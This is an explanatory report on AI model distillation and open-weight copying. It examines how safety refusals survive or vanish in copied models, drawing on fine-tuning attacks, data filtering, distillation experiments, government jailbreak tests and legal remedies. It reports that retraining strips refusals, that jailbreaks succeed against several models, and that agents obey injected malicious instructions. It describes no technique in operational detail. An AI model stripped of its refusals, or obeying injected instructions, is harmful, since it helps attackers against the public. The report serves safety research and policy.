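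According to Garcia and colleagues, Venice.ai offers 144 models through its API, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and models that it advertises as uncensored. One of the uncensored models is a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash altered with Heretic. Venice also paid the creator of a well-known family of uncensored models to modify a Mistral model, and other people have since made 73 repackaged copies of that version. A Venice customer who gets a refusal from Claude can send the request to another model on the same service.

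### Licensed hosting

Cloud companies also run other developers' models with permission. Amazon announced that it would offer OpenAI's two open-weight models on its Bedrock service, and later added 18 more from companies including Mistral, Google, Nvidia and Moonshot, bringing the total to nearly 100 (eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*). The customer gets answers from the developer's own model, unlike with a compatible endpoint.

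Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock or download it and run it on their own hardware. Both groups start with the same weights, and so the same trained refusals. But a Bedrock customer who only sends requests can't edit those weights, and Amazon can close the customer's account or replace the model with a safer version. Amazon can't take back or replace a copy that someone has downloaded.

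Other companies may host Ergo too. Its licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model under an acceptable use policy, but a hosting company with over $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Amazon, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon could require filters or identity checks in that agreement. Smaller hosts can choose which of these to run.

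The developer of a closed model has more leverage, because a cloud company can't run the model without the developer's permission. The developer can make safeguards a condition of hosting and withhold the next version from a host that ignores them. But it has to trust the host's security, since the weights may be stored in the host's data centres.

Even a careful host may not be able to run every check the developer could. TrustList reports that Amazon serves Ergo on Bedrock with "zero data retention", meaning it keeps no record of customers' requests. Businesses with confidential data want this, and Amazon can still check each request as it arrives. But Anthropic found the distillers by comparing patterns across thousands of accounts over weeks, and a host that deletes every request can't search past requests for such patterns.

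## Experiments and tests of what remains in a copied model

When someone runs a copied model without outside filters, the only safeguards left are those in the weights. Researchers can measure these by sending the copy hundreds or thousands of dangerous requests and counting how often it helps. These counts are better evidence about the copy's safeguards than Datapro's charts were about storage protection in the mainframe clones.

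Trained refusals are easy to remove from copied weights, and further training of any kind often weakens them. Dangerous knowledge that a developer kept out of the weights stays out much longer. It is less clear whether a distilled model's weak safeguards come from the copying or from the copier's later decisions.

### Refusals in copied weights

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers attacked the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

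OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues trained it further, after which it refused almost none of them and still did as well on general science questions. They also trained it to be as good as possible at the biology an attacker would need. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored higher than human experts. Part of that rise came from the extra biology training, and part came from ability the released model already had but didn't show because it refused to answer.

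OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and it had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the High level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

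OpenAI therefore justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the model would add little to what attackers already had, rather than by relying on its refusals, which OpenAI had shown it could remove. This argument gets weaker as open-weight models become more capable, and each new model needs its own test.

Some researchers have tried to build refusals that resist retraining. They measure resistance in training steps, each of which shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers that propose a defence often report that it holds for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best ones hold for only several hundred. A likely reason is that inventors test a defence against the attacks they had in mind. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering so that readers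 can compare them.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known attacks that the designers of several defences had not systematically tested. These attacks raised the share of harmful requests that the protected models answered from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

### Knowledge that never entered the weights

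A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a large collection of text and trained new models on the rest.

The filter first searched each document for words associated with the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these words to be suspicious, so the filter kept them. The strictest version discarded all the others. A milder version used a small language model to check the suspicious documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

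Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the harder of two biology tests, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences. Further training on ordinary text, with no attack intended, quickly undid one of the best earlier defences but did not affect the filtered models.

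In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be finding good material to train on. The public research material they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to get. That would stop most amateurs but probably not a government.

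*TamperBench*'s warning about inventors testing their own defences applies here too. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. They also used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. Another defence helped against this, but none that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. However, the model adds less for someone who already has the information.

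OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several sets of biology-related training data by about half, but gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. The two results are probably compatible. A model may need only a few documents to learn a fact, so half of the relevant ones could be enough, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter tried to remove them all.

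Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text without toxic material, and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that facts about a virus appear in a small number of specialised documents, which a developer can filter out, while a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request.

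### How much of the teacher's caution reaches the student

Developers and researchers usually check whether a student has learned the teacher's abilities but not whether it has kept the teacher's safe behaviour, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to pass on refusals from one model to others. They sent about 28,000 dangerous requests in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open-weight student models on its answers, which were mostly refusals. They then tested the students on 3,150 other requests, and GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

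| Model | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |

All three student models gave more unsafe answers after training on thousands of a safer model's cautious responses. Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two increases were not.

Gemma's result shows how to calculate the share of a safeguard that a copy retains, and how misleading that share can be. Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe answers, not refusals, so the closest thing to a refusal rate is the percentage of requests that did not get an unsafe answer:

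- Original (o1-mini): 100 − 3.1 = 96.9 per cent
- Copy (Gemma after distillation): 100 − 21.6 = 78.4 per cent
- Share retained: 78.4 ÷ 96.9 = 81 per cent

Although the copy retained 81 per cent of the original's rate of safe answers, it gave unsafe answers seven times as often (21.6 ÷ 3.1). Before distillation from o1-mini, Gemma had avoided unsafe answers 95.0 per cent of the time, so the process took away some of the caution it already had. A test of a distilled model therefore needs three numbers: the teacher's rate, the student's rate before distillation, and the student's rate afterwards.

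Zhang and colleagues suggest that the kind of refusal in the training data partly explains the students' loss of safety. Another AI model classed 57 per cent of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject. A small student may learn from boundary answers to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When they removed these answers from the training data, two of the models either became safer than before distillation or lost less of their safety. The students also got worse at school mathematics, so the training seems to have damaged them more generally.

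### Distillation on harmless questions

Much of the data distillers collect, such as answers about coding, involves no dangerous requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using three small models that had already learned to refuse dangerous requests. Each then learned from a larger model of the same family, using only harmless instructions.

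Budathoki and colleagues also trained the same students on reference answers to the same instructions, without a teacher. The comparison helps show whether distillation or further training alone caused the damage. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered in two standard sets.

| Student and test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled from a teacher |
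|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Every student became less safe in both kinds of training. In three of the six rows, the student trained without a teacher ended up slightly less safe than the distilled one. In the other three, distillation did more harm, and much more for Llama on HarmBench. A large part of the loss therefore comes from retraining a finished model, whoever wrote the answers. These figures are for one of two ways of formatting the training text. The other way usually did less damage, and almost none to Qwen, so the choice of format can matter as much as the teacher.

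This kind of loss can affect a business that takes a finished open-weight model and trains it on a rival's answers. It does not affect a large laboratory that starts from its own base model, because that model has not yet learned to refuse. The laboratory has to add refusals, either from the teacher's answers or with its own safety training.

Two studies suggest that safe behaviour passes from teacher to student more reliably when someone sets out to pass it on. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher pushed so far towards caution that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned the teacher's safe behaviour but not its habit of refusing harmless requests. *DART* (2026), a study of when models should treat demographic groups differently, reports that a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe, so the researchers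 had to repair the student's behaviour afterwards.

### Habits that pass through ordinary answers

A teacher can also influence a student's behaviour when none of its answers concerns safety. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harming people to complete a task and one less willing. They tested all three models on ManagerBench, whose scenarios make a model choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original avoided the harm in 51 per cent of the scenarios, the reckless version in 25 per cent and the cautious version in 56 per cent.

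Tang and Yen had both versions of the teacher answer the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so both training sets contained correct answers to the same questions and no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained students from other model families and an older Qwen model on one set or the other.

The Qwen student of the cautious teacher avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of the scenarios, and the student of the reckless teacher in 31.0 per cent. This gap of 27.7 points is 88 per cent of the 31.4-point gap between the teachers. For IBM's Granite model, the gap was 23.5 points, or 75 per cent of the teachers' gap. Since only the teacher's disposition differed, this is strong evidence that copying itself can change how a model behaves, even when student and teacher belong to different model families.

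The effect was less reliable with a second teacher, made by Mistral. Granite's students then hardly differed.

Much of the influence came from about 2 per cent of the text, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so a person checking the answers would probably not notice anything wrong. When Tang and Yen left these points out of the training, the gap shrank by 29 per cent for the Qwen student and 59 per cent for Granite. Some influence remained after another model rewrote the answers. Later safety training made the reckless teacher's student more cautious, but still less cautious than the original teacher's student after the same training.

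The two teachers' students showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests. However, the experiment could not have detected whether refusals pass from teacher to student, because the teachers themselves refused almost equally often. On HarmBench, for example, the reckless teacher answered 5.5 per cent of harmful requests and the cautious one 5.0 per cent.

If the same thing happens when a Chinese laboratory distils Claude, it could make the copy safer. A student model that learns coding from a cautious teacher may also pick up some caution, even if the copier wants only the coding ability.

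### Must the teacher and the student be related?

Tang and Yen's experiment builds on a finding from July 2025. Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which did not mention cats. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, the student sometimes developed the same liking for cats. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

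Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A liking for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, in a way that depends on its weights. Training on those numbers produces the same liking in a student with nearly the same weights, but for any other student the changes are noise.

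Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this condition is not strict. If it were, it would rule out most hidden influence between companies, because a Moonshot model and Claude do not share a starting point. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise, among those students, in the probability of naming the animal.

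| Relation of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would not explain even the 774 students in the last row, since it would produce more than 229 only one time in twenty. But the effect is far weaker between unrelated models.

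*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families. When an OLMo model with a preference for cats taught a Qwen model, the student named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. The disagreement with Tang and colleagues may be mostly about method. They tried many training settings and looked for any that worked, which can show that an effect is possible but is a poor guide to how common it is.

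Both results concern lists of numbers, which nobody would collect to copy a model's abilities. Distillers collect written reasoning, which can carry much more of a teacher's style and priorities. This may be why Tang and Yen found large effects across model families while the number experiments found small ones or none.

### Abilities the teacher does not show

A student model can also fail to learn an ability because its teacher never shows that ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to stop producing Korean. This only suppressed the model's Korean, and a little further training brought it back. They did the same with multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

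The researchers then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the one whose Korean had been suppressed. The new model learned English but was much slower to learn Korean when they later tried to teach it. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen any Korean. The distilled model did not acquire the hidden ability, which a copy of the weights would have kept.

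The result depended on which model the training started from. In another test, Lee and colleagues took the original bilingual model and trained it to give the same answers as a model that had never learned Korean. Its answers became almost indistinguishable from the other model's, but it still relearned Korean quickly. Two models can therefore behave alike in ordinary tests even though one of them can quickly recover a removed ability with further training.

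The results were less clear when Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test, trying to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. To save computing power, they partly scrambled the model's weights instead of starting from random ones. The resulting model resisted relearning better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5 per cent. Some other methods had a similar trade-off.

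This suggests that a closed model's refusals could also limit what a copy learns. If Claude refuses to explain a dangerous technique, the explanation won't be in the answers a distiller collects. A student trained only on those answers would not know the technique, even if it had not learned to refuse. But companies rarely train a student only on a rival's answers. They start with a base model that has already been trained on much of the web and may have learned the technique there, so this protection is likely to be weak for publicly available information.

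### Government tests of released models

Experiments on small models do not establish how the large models that companies release behave. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The most resistant DeepSeek model, a later version of R1, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to distract them from the user's task.

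CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But other tests had broadly similar results. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the original R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26 per cent.

These results supported the claim that distilled models lack safeguards, but later tests suggest that the claim is too simple. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another company accused of distilling American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The sample is so small that even a model that refused all 30 requests might comply with up to 10 per cent of similar ones, but GLM-5.2 clearly had some safeguards.

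GLM-5.2 did not apply them consistently. It never refused in ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and develop an attack on software step by step, with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly. But attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked without changes.

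The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or carrying them out in a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could do the same to a well-protected company.

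The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding, because American developers block many requests about hacking, so a distiller would get fewer good examples. But Kimi K3 may have trailed for other reasons, such as less computing power or less training on hacking.

### Why weak safeguards do not prove that copying removed them

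A company that distils a rival's model also makes its own decisions about safety. It may throw away the refusals it has collected, spend little on safety training, or release a model before testing it thoroughly. Any of these could explain DeepSeek's results, and the company might have released an equally unsafe model even if it had never seen an American model's answers.

Differences between Chinese models suggest that such decisions matter. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks that asked for help with hacking, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was easy to jailbreak. If copying alone destroyed safeguards, their results should be more alike. This is only a rough comparison, because the tests differed and nobody outside the companies knows how much each model learned from American ones.

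For the safeguard tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American closed models as the public gets them, with their developers' external filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without such filters. This is a fair comparison of what a person can get from each model, but it cannot show whether GLM-5.2's refusals would be weaker than Claude's if neither model had filters.

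The 2025 comparison offers a partial check because one of the American models was the open-weight gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of jailbroken requests, against 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model resisted the jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's models. The difference would then come mostly from how the weights were trained rather than from missing outside filters. TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, but this can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

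None of these government tests measured what a determined owner could do. CAISI left the refusals in the Chinese models' weights intact and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove them, which agrees with the experiments. OpenAI removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals, so the model's good result against jailbreaks shows how it behaves as released but is little evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

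### An experiment that would separate copying from choice

Refusals proved fragile in both the experiments and the tests of released models, but the results differ on how distillation affects them. Budathoki and colleagues found losses even with harmless data, which suggests that distillation itself is a danger. Tang and Yen found that a cautious teacher can make its student more cautious. GLM-5.2, released by a company accused of distillation, still refuses many dangerous requests. These findings are compatible if retraining weakens old refusals, the teacher makes the student more or less cautious, and the copier's own safety training then has the largest effect. No one has measured all three effects together.

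A laboratory could train six versions of a single base model. Two would learn from answers the laboratory produced itself, two from a rival model's answers, including its refusals, and two from the rival's answers with the refusals removed. All six would train on the same harmless questions and the same amount of text. One version in each pair would then get safety training, which would be the same for all three pairs, and the other would get none. The laboratory would test all six on the same harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and with no outside filters.

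The percentages of harmful requests refused might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Source of the answers | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory itself | 40 | 92 |
| Rival, refusals included | 55 | 93 |
| Rival, refusals removed | 35 | 90 |

With these results, learning from the rival's ordinary answers would lower the score by 5 points without safety training and by 2 points with it. Discarding the rival's refusals would lower it by 20 points without safety training and by 3 points with it. Safety training would add between 38 and 55 points, so weak safeguards in a copy would mostly reflect the choices of whoever made the copy. If the bottom right figure were 60 instead of 90, copying would be much more to blame, because the same safety training would have worked far less well on a model that had learned from the rival.

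The second row could also turn out worse than the third. Zhang and colleagues' student models became less safe after learning from a teacher model's refusals, particularly refusals that discussed a dangerous subject at length.

The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment with several teachers and base models, since results varied so much between Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Granite. It should also retrain each version to see how quickly the refusals disappear and whether dangerous knowledge comes back. Tang and Yen's experiment already includes much of this design, including students that received the same safety training after learning from different teachers. The most useful next step would be to repeat their work with two teachers that are equally capable but differ greatly in how often they refuse.

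## Contracts and laws that reach an AI copy

If a copy's safeguards depend mainly on its maker's choices, the original developer needs a legal way to influence those choices. The law gives developers several ways to stop a copier or make it pay, but few ways to require that the copy be safe. A court that finds a laboratory broke a contract or stole a secret can award damages or order the laboratory to stop, but it would not normally order the laboratory to train its model to refuse requests for weapons recipes. That requirement would have to come from a condition in the developer's licence or from a government rule.

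A right to stop a copy can still be useful in bargaining. A developer could agree not to sue if the copier's model passes certain safety tests, much as IBM let Fujitsu continue under the rules of the secured facility.

| Legal means | Whom it binds | Can it require safeguards in the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Customers who accepted them | Only if the developer permits distillation on that condition |
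| Open-weight licence | People who accepted it, and perhaps everyone who copies the weights | Yes, if the developer wrote in such a condition |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies protected material | Only through a licence |
| Trade secret law | Anyone who improperly takes or uses the secret | No |
| US export controls and sanctions | Listed companies and those who deal with them | Not in their present form |
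| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, for the most capable models |

### Terms of service

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. A customer who does so breaks the contract, even if the answers are neither secret nor protected by copyright.

Anthropic's terms bind only the customers who accepted them. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from resellers, so the resellers may have broken those terms while SenseTime never agreed to them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

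IBM's victory over LzLabs suggests a way around this. The English court held LzLabs liable for procuring its subsidiary's breach of IBM's licence, although LzLabs had not signed the licence. An AI developer could bring a similar claim against a laboratory for paying a reseller to break the developer's terms. The developer would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the terms, and collecting damages would be difficult if the laboratory were in China.

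American courts may also refuse to enforce some of these terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. The judge thought X was using its terms to create a private version of copyright over posts that belonged to its users. An AI developer has a better case, because it generates the answers on its own machines for paying customers, but a distiller could still argue that the developer's terms create a private version of copyright.

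No American AI developer is publicly known to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. News reports from August and October 2026 describe many lawsuits against American AI companies for training on other people's work, but none by those companies against distillers. A lawsuit would force the developer to show its evidence and let the accused laboratory challenge it. That would help settle how much the laboratory copied, but it could also reveal how the developer detects distillation.

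A developer could sell permission to distil its model on condition that the student model passes agreed safety tests. This would give honest customers a lawful way to distil, but it would not stop a laboratory that uses false accounts.

### Licences for open weights

The licence determines what people may do with open weights, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026). DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive standard licence, and expressly allowed people to distil the model. Removing R1's refusals does not break that licence.

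Meta's Llama licences are stricter. They forbid uses such as developing weapons, and companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids removing safety measures. This is a rare private rule that directly protects a safeguard in the weights, but it has not stopped people from publishing uncensored versions of Llama. To enforce the rule, Meta would have to find each publisher and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost.

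Suppose a developer publishes weights on condition that every host runs a filter for bioweapon requests. Company A accepts the licence, downloads the file and gives it to Company B, which never accepts the licence and runs no filter. If the developer has copyright in the weights, B needs permission to copy them and has it only if it runs the filter, so the developer can sue B for infringement. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract with A, and the developer may have no claim against B.

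The developer can require A to pass the same terms on to B, and some licences do this. But if A ignores the requirement, the developer has no contract with B. The value of a safety condition therefore depends heavily on whether copyright covers weights, since copyright can bind B without a contract.

### Copyright in weights and answers

It is unsettled whether copyright covers the trillions of numbers that make up a model. American copyright protects works with a human author. A developer can argue that its engineers chose the training data, designed the model and guided its training. An opponent can reply that an automatic process calculated the numbers and nobody chose any of them. The claim to copyright in the code that runs the model is stronger, because people have usually written at least part of it, and copyright has covered computer programs for decades.

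Copyright law is clearer about a model's answers. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of what the model produces. Two months later an appeals court in Washington held that a work must have a human author. So most of the answers that distillers collect probably have no US copyright, though a person who substantially edits an answer can own the result.

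Even if copyright protected an answer, the developer might not own it. Since 2023, OpenAI's terms have assigned the company's rights in each answer to the customer. This suits businesses, which don't want OpenAI to own their reports and software. But OpenAI would have trouble suing a distiller for copying answers that the distiller or another customer owns.

In February 2025, Thomson Reuters won a copyright ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal search tool on material based on the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law. The judge rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, partly because the two products competed. Ross appealed. The ruling gives developers some help because it counted competition against fair use, but human editors had written the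 headnotes, so it does not show that a developer can claim copyright in what its model writes.

### Trade secrets

A developer that keeps its weights on secured servers has a strong claim that they are a trade secret. The weights are valuable because rivals lack them, and the developer works hard to keep them secret. Someone who stole them would be in a position similar to Hitachi's.

Ordinary answers are much harder to claim as secrets. The developer sells them to anyone who pays, and American law lets a competitor study a product it has obtained honestly to learn how it works. In this respect, a single answer from Claude is more like IBM's published manual than the stolen workbooks.

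The law may treat collecting millions of a model's answers differently from collecting a few. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 American appeals court case, a company gave individual insurance quotations free to the public, and a rival hired someone to collect millions of them automatically. The court held that taking so many could amount to stealing a trade secret even if no single quotation was secret. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers, taken together, reveal something that no customer could learn from a few.

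Hidden reasoning is an even stronger case, because the developer deliberately withholds it. OpenAI described distillers manipulating its model into reproducing this reasoning, which looks more like taking a secret than buying a product. But customers are allowed to prompt the model, so a court would have to decide whether using manipulative prompts to extract the reasoning is improper.

Computer fraud law might cover the stolen passwords and payment cards that some distillers allegedly used. It is doubtful that it also covers a customer who logs in legitimately and then breaks the terms, because in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access to a computer. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks neither computer fraud law nor trade secret law is likely to be enough against distillation on this scale.

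The US government could also punish trade secret theft with sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. But that law covers significant thefts of trade secrets, so the government would first have to conclude that the distillers had taken something secret.

Liability under trade secret law does not depend on safety, so a thief who improved a stolen model's refusals would be just as liable as one who removed them.

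### Interfaces after Google v. Oracle

The operator of a compatible endpoint has the least to fear from copyright. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court considered about 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied from the Java programming system to use in its Android phones. These lines named and organised the functions that programmers could call. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions, as Amdahl had built its own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions.

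The court ruled by six votes to two that Google's copying was fair use. The copied lines were about 0.4 per cent of the 2.86 million in the Java interface, and they let programmers use skills they already had on a new kind of device. The court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers interfaces, but did not decide whether it does.

A rival that imitates OpenAI's request format could be worse off than Google in one way, because a compatible endpoint may compete directly for OpenAI's existing customers, while Android put Java's interface on smartphones. But the endpoint copies far less, mostly a few addresses and the names of fields such as "model" and "messages". OpenAI's published software for making these requests also carries a licence that lets others reuse it. A lawsuit over the format alone therefore seems unlikely to succeed.

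European law also favours imitators. In 2012 the EU's highest court held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* that copyright in a program does not protect what the program does or the format of its data files. None of this requires the operator to run a filter. Even if OpenAI did own the format, it could demand filters only as a condition of a licence.

### American export controls and sanctions

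The US government can act against companies that private contracts do not reach. Its main tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with goods or technology that American export rules cover, and the department often refuses to grant one.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote on 15 October that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. On 25 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others to its Entity List for a different reason. The official rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but does not accuse them of having done so.

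The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but the company has since released GLM-5.2, a capable model that anyone can download. The listing also gives the American government no say over what the model refuses to do.

Restrictions on chips may have more effect on the pace of copying. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, a gap expected to stretch to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to computing abroad. Slowing a laboratory does not necessarily make it more careful, and a shortage of computing power could make distillation more attractive, because it can improve a model with relatively little computing power.

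In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the closed weights of the most powerful models but exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

### The bills on distillation

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to share information with American developers and to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department then told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a message to Beijing. The head of the White House science office later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot rejected the claim, according to eWeek.

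Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none of these bills had become law by early December.

| Bill | Last reported step | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April | Identify distillers publicly and allow sanctions |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Introduced in both houses in July | Let developers share information about attacks |
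| BLADE Act | Introduced on 5 August and sent to the Senate Banking Committee | Identify distillers and require sanctions |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sponsors announced it on 22 October | Create voluntary standards against distillation |

The first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), gave the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the networks that supply them with accounts. In the version its sponsors introduced, a committee of officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American property.

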